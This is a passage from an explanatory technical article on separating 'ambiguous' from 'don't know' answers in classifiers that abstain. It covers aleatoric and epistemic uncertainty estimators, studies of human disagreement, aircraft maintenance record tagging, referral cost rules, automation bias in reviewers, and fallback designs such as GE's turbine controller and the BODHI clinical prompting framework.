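If the true rate of confident answers is $p$ and the test has $n$ independent inputs, the standard error of the measured rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For the 150 confident answers among 500 near inputs, this gives a 95% interval of about 26% to 34%. Even if none of the 500 had received a confident answer, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. The formula assumes that the photographs are independent, but a classifier tends to respond similarly to photographs of the same breed. Fifty photographs of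 each of ten omitted breeds therefore make a better test than 500 photographs of one breed.

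## Checking that "ambiguous" and "don't know" report different things

A classifier gives no confident label when it answers "ambiguous" or "don't know", so swapping these two answers at random would not change its coverage, confident accuracy or confident error rate. Three answers are more useful than two only if "ambiguous" and "don't know" are given to different kinds of input.

### Two predictions and a test

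The classifier should answer "ambiguous" most often where people disagree about the label, and it should keep doing so as the training data grow. It should answer "don't know" most often on inputs unlike its training data, and less often once the builder adds labelled examples of them.

Suppose the number of training examples within a fixed radius varies at random around some average, and the classifier predicts the more common label. The table shows what to expect as the data grow, both in a region where all examples share a label and in one where 30% have a different label. Each cell gives the calculated chances of a confident, an ambiguous and a don't-know answer.

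| Average number of neighbours | All examples share a label | 70% have one label, 30% another |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% / 0% / 37% | 37% / 13% / 50% |
| 4 | 98% / 0% / 2% | 28% / 66% / 6% |
| 16 | 100% / 0% / 0% | 1% / 99% / 0% |

With little data, even an input from the divided region gets "don't know" half the time. A test at a single size of training set could therefore miss the distinction. The following test varies the size:

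1. Take test images that many people have labelled. CIFAR-10H, for example, has about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Set aside any images whose status annotators could not settle, like the 980 in Fi-ImageNet-1k.
2. Measure disagreement on each image by its entropy, $-\sum_k \pi_k \log_2 \pi_k$, where $\pi_k$ is the share of people who chose label $k$. This is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 for an even split between two labels. Compare the average for each of the three answers.
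3. Repeat the run with a quarter, half and all of the stored examples, without changing the radius.
4. Add labelled examples of one kind of novel input, such as dogs in snow, and run the test on other photographs of that kind. Don't-know answers should become rarer there, while ambiguous answers elsewhere should stay about as common.

Step 4 needs novel inputs whose label is on the classifier's list. Suppose the builder of a dog-breed classifier adds photographs of cats labelled "cat". A new cat will then have cats as neighbours, but the classifier still can't predict "cat". It will still answer "don't know", but because of contrary evidence instead of an empty justification set. To see any change, the builder would have to count the empty sets separately or retrain the classifier with the new label.

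*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes another useful check, which is to replace 10% to 50% of the training labels at random. This should raise aleatoric uncertainty and leave epistemic uncertainty unchanged. Dividing the percentage increase in the epistemic measure by the percentage increase in the aleatoric measure gives 0 for perfect separation and 1 for none. If a builder changes only the stored labels and the justification set has a fixed radius, the number of empty sets stays exactly the same, because the search for neighbours ignores labels. But contrary evidence will produce some new don't-know answers, for example where an input's only neighbour now has the wrong label. The published don't-know answer combines both cases, so it fails this check, although empty sets alone would pass.

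### How well uncertainty matches human disagreement

Virani and colleagues report their ambiguous and don't-know answers together, so evidence on whether the two differ has to come from related methods. Most studies use a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the inputs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) reports correlations of only 0.24 to 0.55 between models' uncertainty and human disagreement. The tests used CIFAR-10H and FER+, a collection of face images with several people's judgements of each expression.

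*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a system that refers ambiguous faces to a person and rejects unfamiliar inputs. Its aleatoric score correlated with annotator disagreement on FER+ at 0.657, but its epistemic score, which is intended to detect unfamiliar inputs, correlated almost as strongly, at 0.586. Disputed faces still mostly had high aleatoric scores and unfamiliar inputs mostly had high epistemic scores, so the two scores together were more informative than either alone.

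In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), training on disagreement labels raised the aleatoric score's correlation with disagreement to 0.785, compared with 0.523 for a method that did not use them. The corresponding correlation for the epistemic score stayed between 0.279 and 0.287.

### Voted labels hide disagreement

The match may be weak because most datasets keep only the majority label. Suppose 70% of doctors would call a certain type of skin lesion benign and 30% would call it malignant. The dataset records every such lesion as "benign", so a new lesion of this type has unanimous neighbours and gets a confident answer. If the dataset instead recorded one randomly chosen doctor's opinion for each lesion, the chance that ten neighbours were all "benign" would be $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8%.

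Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show that voted labels also distort calibration. They study temperature scaling, which divides a network's scores by a number $T$ before the softmax. A $T$ below 1 makes the probabilities more extreme. In their artificial example, one of three clusters has a 70/30 split between labels, but the voted label is always the majority one. Fitting $T$ to the voted labels gave 0.62. This lowered the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 3.25% to 1.11% when they counted the voted label as correct, but raised it from 6.26% to 9.64% when they drew the correct label from the 70/30 split.

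Fitting to the full distribution of people's labels largely corrected this. On four datasets, two with real disagreement and two with simulated medical disagreement, the best method had 55% to 87% less error than temperature scaling. A simpler method did as well with one person's label per example as with the full distribution. A variant that needed only the voted labels reduced the error by 9% to 77%.

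A justification set could just as easily store one person's label per example, though Tao and colleagues did not test this change there. Since a single dissenting label makes an answer ambiguous, the builder would probably also need to require a minimum share of dissenting labels. Otherwise one careless annotator could have the same effect as a real dispute.

### A kernel estimate of conflict and sparsity

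Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, derive separate measures of conflicting and missing evidence from an input's neighbours. Suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that input $x$ belongs to class 1. A weighted vote of the training examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ gives the estimate

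$$\hat\eta(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x - x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_i K(x - x_i)}.$$

The kernel $K$ is a weight that decreases with distance. Even the best possible classifier makes an error at $x$ with probability $\min(\eta, 1-\eta)$, which is the measure of aleatoric uncertainty. A classifier that relies on $\hat\eta$ makes more errors, but the extra probability is at most $2\,|\hat\eta - \eta|$. With enough training data, $\hat\eta - \eta$ follows approximately a bell curve centred at zero, with variance

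$$\tau^2(x) = \frac{C\,\eta(x)\,(1 - \eta(x))}{N\,p(x)}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $p(x)$ is their density at $x$, and $C$ depends on the kernel. The average size of a value drawn from this curve is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\tau$, so the two measures are

$$U_a(x) = \min(\eta(x),\, 1-\eta(x)), \qquad U_e(x) = 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\tau(x).$$

If the kernel gives equal weight to every example within a fixed radius and none to the rest, $\tau^2$ becomes $\eta(1-\eta)/m$, where $m$ is the number of neighbours. Some examples:

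| Neighbours of class 0 and class 1 | $U_a$ | $U_e$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 90 and 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 100 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the neighbours' labels are evenly split, $U_a$ stays the same however many neighbours there are, while $U_e$ falls as their number grows, as predicted. But a single neighbour gives the same result as a hundred that share a label, because $U_e$ depends on the variance of the labels as well as the density. To save time, Kotelevskii and colleagues use only the nearest examples, and if these all share a label, $U_e$ is zero however far away they are. A builder who needs to measure only sparsity can use the density $p(x)$.

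$U_e$ was good at finding unfamiliar images. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, its AUROC on three unfamiliar test sets was 90% to 97%, compared with 77% to 82% for the highest softmax probability. For ImageNet, its AUROC on two test sets was 99.5% and 82.4%, compared with 80.4% and 28.2%. One of these sets contains new classes and the other contains artistic versions of known classes, but the paper's text and table differ on which result belongs to which set. These tests don't show whether $U_e$ stays low on familiar but ambiguous images.

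The neighbours' vote matched the network's label for 97.5% of the CIFAR-100 test images. On average, the mismatches were around the 95th percentile of $U_a$. Evidence against a prediction therefore seems to come mostly from regions where labels conflict, which is another reason to report such evidence separately from an empty set.

### One set of probabilities for all three answers

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz combine the two uncertainties in a single list of probabilities. Their method, unified uncertainty calibration, adds a "none of these" class to the classifier's $c$ labels. The new class's score depends on $u(x)$, a measure of how unfamiliar the input is, such as the distance to its nearest neighbours. The method computes $u$ for held-out familiar inputs and relabels the 5% with the highest values as "none of these". It then fits a curve $\tau_u$ that converts $u$ into the new class's score,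 so that a softmax over all $c+1$ scores predicts the new labels well.

With two labels, (0.9, 0.1, 0.0) means a confident answer, (0.4, 0.6, 0.0) an ambiguous one and (0.1, 0.0, 0.9) "don't know". Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz compared this method with a plain cutoff on $u$. With nearest-neighbour distance as $u$, the share of unfamiliar images that wrongly received an ImageNet label fell from 73% to 68% on a near test set and from 59% to 51% on a far one. Errors on familiar images fell from 27.4% to 27.1%, but errors on corrupted images rose by one percentage point.

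The method makes fewer errors partly because it lets the two uncertainties affect each other, which weakens the distinction between the answers. Suppose two inputs are equally unfamiliar, each with a score of 1 for "none of these". If the label scores are 3 and 0, the probabilities are 0.84 and 0.04 for the labels and 0.11 for "none of these", so the input gets the first label. If the label scores are 0.8 and 0.7, the probabilities are 0.32, 0.29 and 0.39. "None of these" now has the highest probability, so the program answers "don't know" because the labels conflict. A builder who wants to know why the program withheld a label should therefore also record $u(x)$.

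### Do existing estimators separate the two?

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested 19 methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Twelve of these produce many predictions for each input, for example from several separately trained networks. A standard formula splits the entropy of the average prediction into two parts. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual predictions, and the epistemic part is the remainder, which reflects how much the predictions differ. When the average of two networks' predictions is 50/50 between two labels, the uncertainty is all aleatoric if both networks predict 50/50, and all epistemic if each is certain of a different label.

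In practice, the two parts rose and fell together. On ImageNet, their rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods, and on CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.88 for eleven of them. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet's training data and so have fewer similar examples, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

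A detector based on Mahalanobis distance and the uncertainty of an ordinary network's output worked better as a pair, and the correlation between them was only 0.15. The detector was practically uncorrelated with human disagreement, whereas most other methods had correlations of 0.37 to 0.46. It was the best at detecting corrupted images, but it had been trained on corruptions of the same severity, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level. The pair resembles a scheme that takes "don't know" from distance and "ambiguous" from evidence about the labels.

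Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, reply that the two kinds of uncertainty may really be highly correlated. They define epistemic uncertainty as regret, which is a classifier's extra error compared with the best possible classifier, and estimate it from images that many people have labelled. On CIFAR-10H, the true aleatoric uncertainty and the regret had a correlation of 0.87, as would happen if the networks did worst on images that people disagree about. The correlations that Mucsányi and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 are therefore weak evidence of a failure, though the two studies use different measures. Their ImageNet result is harder to explain this way.

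For the same reason, few datasets can show whether separate estimates are useful. Paplhám and colleagues found two in which total error and regret clearly ranked the images differently. On those two, the best combination of a method's two estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the optimum than the better estimate alone. They also found that how well a method detected unfamiliar images was only weakly related to how well it estimated regret. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation between the two rankings of methods was 0.18 for near images and 0.04 for far ones. A builder should therefore decide whether "don't know" is meant to flag unfamiliar inputs or avoidable errors, and test for that.

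In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) took real measurements from 13 datasets and generated artificial outcomes from known rules and noise, so they could calculate both uncertainties exactly without human labels. When they defined epistemic uncertainty as the spread of the rules that remain plausible, the true correlation between the two uncertainties averaged 0.42. For all but one method, the correlation between the estimates exceeded the true one by at most 0.15. The excess was larger when they also counted the model's systematic errors as epistemic. Wizgall and colleagues, who include Mucsányi, conclude that the problem is less severe than the earlier study suggested. All their tasks involved predicting numbers, so the result may not carry over to classifiers.

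### Objections to dividing uncertainty in two

Some researchers reject the division. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that two categories can't capture all the quantities researchers care about, and propose starting from the decision someone has to make. *A Relativistic Perspective of Reliability in Machine Learning*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that the division doesn't fit how machine learning works in practice. It proposes judging reliability relative to a family of possible models, the available data and a sceptic who tries to profit by betting against the predictions.

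Verma's *A Relativistic Perspective of Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a long essay on the same argument, gives the example of a forecaster who predicts a 50% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on half of all days. A sceptic who knows nothing else can't make money by betting at those odds. But if it rains on 80% of summer days and 20% of winter days, a sceptic who knows the season can, because some of the uncertainty that looked like irreducible chance came from missing information.

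An "ambiguous" answer can also reflect a missing measurement. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) points out that adding a measurement creates more empty space between the examples. If the radius stays the same, an input that was ambiguous with one measurement may have no neighbours with two, and the answer becomes "don't know". The same input can therefore get either answer, depending on the embedding and the radius.

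Verma also objects to defining epistemic uncertainty as distance from the truth, because anyone who could measure that distance would already know the truth. Measuring agreement between models doesn't solve this problem. Several networks trained on digits might all label a picture of a shirt as "3", but their agreement would show only that they had no labels other than digits.

A three-answer scheme is compatible with most of this objection. Ambiguous answers and empty sets are both relative to the stored data and the embedding, much as the ICML paper recommends, and neither requires knowing the truth. The builder can test the practical question of whether more examples of the same kind would change the answer. The objection does rule out telling users that an ambiguous case is undecidable, since a further measurement might settle it.

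### Distance and what the data settle

Distance from the training data can fail to reveal an unfamiliar input. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on measurements of white wines and tested whether various scores could pick out red ones. The distance to the ten nearest examples had an AUROC of 0.981. When they selected red and white wines that were equally far from the training data by Mahalanobis distance, the ten-neighbour score fell to 0.567, barely better than guessing. The matching made some fall inevitable, but a classifier trained on both colours still reached 0.954, so the wines differed in ways that distance missed. A classifier that uses distance to decide when to answer "don't know" will miss novel inputs like these.

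Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exactness at Inference* that distance is also an unreliable guide for queries far from the training data, because the data can still settle their answers. Their task is to predict $\sin(u)$, where $u = x^2 + y^2$, from the coordinates $x$ and $y$. The training points cover values of $u$ from 1 to 4.84, and the queries lie further out, with $u$ up to 16. Since the sine repeats every $2\pi$, a query at $u = 8$ has the same answer as a point at $8 - 2\pi \approx 1.72$, which is inside the training range. A query at $u = 13$ corresponds to $13 - 4\pi \approx 0.43$, which is outside it.

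By this criterion, the training data settled 56.3% of the distant queries. The settled queries were on average further from the training points than the unsettled ones, at 1.16 against 0.82. In a random pair of one settled and one unsettled query, the settled one was further away 69% of the time. Disagreement among six neural networks was also misleading, as it was higher for the settled query in 67% of such pairs. A program that searched for an exact formula recovered the sine and answered the settled queries with almost no error.

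However, the data determine the answers to these queries only for someone who knows or has discovered that the function repeats. When Rocha and colleagues removed the sine from the program's building blocks, the program returned a wrong formula, although its poor fit to the training data showed the error. The six networks had not found the rule either. Their average error was above 4 on both groups of queries, even though the function's values stay between −1 and 1, so it would have been right for those networks to withhold an answer on every distant query.

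The task is also far simpler than classifying photographs. It has two inputs, no noise and a short exact formula, whereas nobody knows such a formula for telling a husky from a malamute. The result matters more for a classifier whose labels follow an exact rule, such as one that decides whether an equation is correct. Arithmetic can determine whether an equation with very large numbers is correct, even though the equation may be unlike any training example.

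Image classifiers fall in between, because builders often know some changes that don't affect the label, such as brightening every pixel. Standardising brightness before searching for neighbours brings a brightened image back into the training range, just as subtracting $2\pi$ does for a query. The builder has to choose these changes separately for each task, because mirroring a photograph of a dog doesn't change the dog's breed, but mirroring a "b" turns it into a "d".

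## Acting on each kind of answer

Distinguishing three kinds of answer is useful only if each leads to a different action. A program can use a confident answer without a person checking it. After an ambiguous answer, a person can choose among the candidate labels or take another measurement that might separate them. A don't-know answer with an empty justification set calls for an expert, a fallback that doesn't rely on the classifier, or labelled examples of the unfamiliar kind. If the classifier answers "don't know" because the evidence contradicts its prediction, someone should check both the classifier and the neighbours' labels.

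### Tagging aircraft maintenance records

Iyer and colleagues used the justification scheme to decide which aircraft repair records a program could tag without review. After repairing an aircraft, engineers describe the fault and the repair in free text, and someone files the record under a chapter of a standard catalogue, such as chapter 32 for landing gear or chapter 73 for engine fuel and control. A fleet of 300 aircraft produces over 1,000 records a day.

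The researchers started with 142,813 records and 454 tags, then kept only the eight most common tags, which cover about 55,000 records. They used four fifths of these records for training and the rest for testing. The base classifier was BERT-tiny, a very small version of Google's language model BERT, with an extra layer of 128 units and a softmax. For each new record, the program finds the nearest training records in BERT's output and in the extra layer.

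Iyer and colleagues tested BERT both as Google had trained it and after further training (fine-tuning) on the maintenance records. The fine-tuned version used three neighbours. The last two rows of this table are calculated from their rounded figures.

| | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Base classifier's accuracy on all records | 80% | 94% |
| Coverage | 51% | 83% |
| Confident accuracy | 97% | 98% |
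| Confident error rate | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Accuracy of the other predictions | 62% | 74% |

Fine-tuning barely changed the error rate among confident answers but cut the share of records that people would have to tag from 49% to 17%. The fine-tuned classifier gets about 60 of every 1,000 records wrong. About 43 of these errors are among the 170 records it passes to a person, so about one in four of those records needs correcting.

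### Where the combined accuracy comes from

Iyer and colleagues estimate that the program without fine-tuning and a human expert would together be almost 94% accurate. The calculation is

$$0.51 \times 0.97 + 0.49 \times 0.90 = 0.936.$$

The same calculation gives 96.6% for the fine-tuned version. But the 0.90 is an assumption, because the study didn't have anyone tag the remaining records. It matches the accuracy Iyer and colleagues report for human taggers in aviation, who make mistakes because of fatigue and the volume of records. That figure covers all records, whereas the expert in this system would see only the ones the program couldn't tag confidently.

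Suppose people get 90% of all records right, but 97% of those the program tags confidently. They must then get only 83% of the others right, and the combined accuracy is

$$0.51 \times 0.97 + 0.49 \times 0.83 = 0.90.$$

This is exactly what people achieve alone. The combination is more accurate than people alone only if the program beats them on the confident records. The estimated gain of 3.6 percentage points therefore depends on people getting 10% of those records wrong too. They might, if most of their mistakes come from fatigue. Iyer and colleagues also hypothesize that people will become more accurate with fewer records to tag. Even if accuracy didn't improve, the system would halve the tagging work.

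The program's accuracy is also uncertain, because it measures agreement with tags that people assigned. If 10% of those tags were random mistakes, no program could agree with much more than 90% of them. The fine-tuned classifier agrees with 94%, so either the tags are more than 90% accurate or some of the mistakes follow a pattern that the classifier has learned to repeat. In the second case, some confident answers are wrong but count as right. Experts could check this by retagging a few hundred of the confident records without seeing the old tags.

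### Records outside the eight tags

Iyer and colleagues say that low reliability can reveal a record with new content, which a person should handle. But their version uses the $k$ nearest examples, so it can't report missing evidence. A record about a part that no training record mentions still has three nearest neighbours in each layer, and if they all have the predicted tag, the program files it without review.

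The test included only records with one of the eight tags, but 60% of the records in the full collection have one of the other 446. Suppose an airline runs the fine-tuned classifier on 1,000 records, 400 of which have one of the eight tags. It answers confidently on 332 of those 400 and gets about 7 wrong. If it also answers confidently on 10% of the other 600, that adds 60 errors, and the accuracy of its confident answers falls from 98% to 83%.

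Training on all 454 tags would remove most of this problem, but Iyer and colleagues expect it to lower coverage. Setting a maximum distance for neighbours would also help.

### When a referral is worth its price

Let $e_c$ be the chance that the classifier's label is wrong and $e_p$ the chance that a reviewer's label is wrong. If a wrong label costs $E$ and a referral costs $R$, the referral is worth its price when

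$$(e_c - e_p)\,E > R.$$

Chow's rule for bank cheques is the special case in which the reviewer never makes a mistake.

For a rough value of $R$, Iyer and colleagues say that one engineer can take up to 15 days to correct 10,000 records. With eight-hour days, that is 43 seconds per record. If tagging a new record takes just as long, the rule gives these results for the fine-tuned classifier:

| Records | Classifier wrong | Reviewer wrong | Review pays if a wrong tag costs more than |
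|---|---|---|---|
| not confident | 26% | 10% | 4.6 minutes |
| not confident | 26% | 20% | 13 minutes |
| not confident | 26% | 30% | never pays |
| confident | 2% | 1% | 72 minutes |

Correcting a wrong tag later takes 43 seconds, so review is worthwhile only if a wrong tag also does other harm, such as hiding a recurring fault from an engineer who searches the records.

A builder deciding how strict to make the classifier should apply the rule only to the additional referrals. In the tumour example from the first section, the stricter setting referred another 400 tumours and avoided 11 confident errors. Even if the pathologist is never wrong, the stricter setting is worthwhile only if an error is more than 36 times as bad as a referral. If the pathologist gets 1% of the 400 wrong, the net reduction is 7 errors and the threshold rises to 57 times.

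"Ambiguous" and "don't know" answers need separate calculations. Choosing between two candidate tags may take a reviewer a few seconds, while an unfamiliar record may need a specialist. The reviewer's chance of being wrong may also differ, and it can depend on what the program shows.

### How suggestions and abstentions affect people

In *Know What Not To Know*, Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) studied people working with a classifier that abstains. Their 108 participants read phrases from shoppers' descriptions and decided whether each shopper wanted a laptop or a jacket. Twenty phrases were clear and ten were ambiguous. Simulated software suggested the right label for every clear phrase. For the ambiguous ones, it gave one group correct suggestions, another wrong ones and the third none.

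On the ambiguous phrases, participants chose the right label 76% of the time with correct suggestions, 69% with none and 42% with wrong ones. The difference between 76% and 69% was not statistically significant. More than half of the participants who received wrong suggestions said the suggestions had not influenced them. All three groups rated the software as about equally competent and trustworthy, so abstaining did not noticeably damage its reputation. However, the software never abstained on a clear phrase, and users may have less patience with software that often does.

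These figures give a rough idea of when a suggestion helps. If a suggestion is right with probability $q$, and its effect doesn't depend on the mix of right and wrong suggestions, participants' accuracy would be $0.76q + 0.42(1-q)$. This exceeds the 69% accuracy without a suggestion only when $q$ is above 79%. In the maintenance study, the predictions without a confident answer were right 62% or 74% of the time, so a reviewer might do better without seeing them. The comparison is loose because the accuracy figures come from online volunteers working with shoppers' phrases, and expert taggers may be better at resisting a bad suggestion.

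Iyer and colleagues propose showing the candidate tags from the justification set instead. A list avoids favouring one tag, and for ambiguous answers it includes the right tag at least as often as the prediction is right. It also saves the reviewer from searching through hundreds of chapters. But if the right tag is missing, the list may lead the reviewer towards a wrong one. Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment can't show whether such a list helps or misleads reviewers, because it used only two labels, and a list of both gives no more help than abstaining.

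An abstention can also make people less accurate than they would be without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*, a 2025 study with clinicians, used an AI that made several predictions about each patient and withheld some of them. Withholding predictions partly offset the harm inaccurate ones did to treatment decisions. However, the clinicians missed more conditions and undertreated patients more often than they did without AI. This happened among clinicians new to AI but not among experienced ones, although the two groups also differed in age and profession. A reviewer's accuracy without AI is therefore not a safe estimate of $e_p$.

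Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Participants with access to the advice almost never said they didn't know. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalising mistakes reduced the effect but did not remove it. A builder could therefore ask reviewers for their own label before showing the candidates, and let them answer "can't tell".

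Reviewers may also have to justify disagreeing with a tool. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) describe a doctor who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as probably malignant. To overrule the tool, the doctor has to document and justify the decision not to take a biopsy. They argue that hospitals can't rely on a doctor's review as a failsafe.

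Evidence from similar cases may help users make better decisions. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) discusses an experiment with 272 people that compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve people's decisions, but showing how it had performed on similar past cases did, especially when it was confident but wrong. Iyer and colleagues' display of neighbouring records is similar, but it shows the records' tags and not whether the program predicted them correctly. A builder could add that information from held-out records, for example by stating that the program got eight of the ten most similar ones right.

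### Reverting to an older algorithm

A wind turbine's controller can't wait for a reviewer. For such cases, GE's "Humble AI" programme, which also includes the maintenance study, proposed an automatic fallback. *Judgment Call* (Guterl, 2019), an article on GE's website, describes an algorithm that adjusts a turbine's blades using a model built from past data. When conditions leave the model's "region of competency", the controller reverts to an older algorithm that produces less power but behaves predictably. Colin Parris, then head of software at GE's research centre, said a range of temperatures and pressures could define this region.

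GE piloted the new algorithm on a wind farm with two turbines and on gas turbines, and energy output rose by 1% or 2% in both pilots. Those gains measure the benefit of the algorithm rather than the fallback, and Guterl gives no figures for how often the controllers reverted or for any damage this prevented. Parris expected later versions to request new data whenever conditions were unfamiliar.

Checking the range of each variable separately can miss an unfamiliar combination. If the training data contain only cold days with strong wind and hot days with light wind, a hot day with strong wind is within both ranges. A search for neighbours would find no similar day, so the justification scheme could trigger the fallback when the range check would not.

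A fallback like this can be much cheaper than a human review. Suppose a turbine earns $100 an hour, reverting loses 2% of that, and a breakdown costs $1 million. Reverting for an hour is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a breakdown by more than 2 in a million, so the builder can set a very cautious cutoff. But the older algorithm has to be safer in the conditions that trigger the fallback, and years of reliable service in ordinary weather don't show how it would handle a once-in-a-century gust.

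The fallback can also be another AI model, but this doesn't always help. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a study by Fanconi and van der Schaar in which using a confidence score to decide which medical questions to pass on did not improve cost-efficiency.

### Medical AI that asks for more information

A system can also respond to uncertainty by gathering more information about the case. *CURE-AI*, a proposal for clinical AI, gives the example of a patient who probably has high blood sugar but whose glucose monitor has not transmitted 12 hours of data. The system pauses and requests the missing readings instead of recommending insulin. Unlike collecting training data, requesting these readings can resolve the patient's case without changing the classifier.

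A group led by MIT researchers proposed a broader version for language models, called BODHI, in *An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Arslan, Benke and colleagues, 2026). BODHI works through instructions to an existing model and requires no retraining. According to The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers look to create a more ‘humble’ AI*, the model first writes an analysis that estimates its uncertainty, lists missing information and drafts one or two clarifying questions. It then writes a reply for the clinician.

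The reply depends on the model's confidence and on how complex the case is. When the model is highly confident, it proceeds, and in a complex case it also considers alternatives. When it is uncertain, it asks for clarification in a simpler case and refers a complex one to a human expert. *BODHI Framework*, the project's website, also describes complexity as the clinical stakes. The cost rule is similar in that the same uncertainty justifies a referral only when a mistake would be serious enough.

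Arslan and colleagues tested BODHI on 200 written cases from HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult medical questions, using two small OpenAI models that are now outdated. They ran each case five times per model. The share of replies with appropriate clarifying questions rose from 7.8% to 97.3% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0% to 73.5% for GPT-4o-mini. The Brighter Side of News reports that overall quality scores rose from 2.5% to 19.1% and from 0% to 2.2%, respectively, while communication scores fell by about 12 percentage points for both models.

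The increase in questions is weak evidence that the models can detect when a case needs more information, because the instructions tell them to draft questions. Perhaps nearly all of these difficult cases needed one. But if a model drafts a question for every case, the questions don't help a doctor tell a doubtful case from a clear one. The uncertainty estimate also comes from the model itself and isn't checked against similar training examples.

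*CLEAR* (2026) tested medical language models on multiple-choice questions and found that changing the instructions didn't change the models' overall behaviour. It describes their lack of humility as a bias that better prompts can't easily fix. BODHI's results are more encouraging, but they don't directly conflict with *CLEAR*'s, because BODHI's instructions are more elaborate and its test rewards different behaviour.

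Maximin Lange, one of BODHI's developers, cautions in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) that the group has tested it only on written cases, not in clinical work. MIT News' *How to create “humble” AI* reports that the group plans to introduce BODHI to clinicians at Beth Israel Lahey Health, a hospital network in Massachusetts. A trial there could include routine cases that need no further information, to check whether the model answers them without asking for more.
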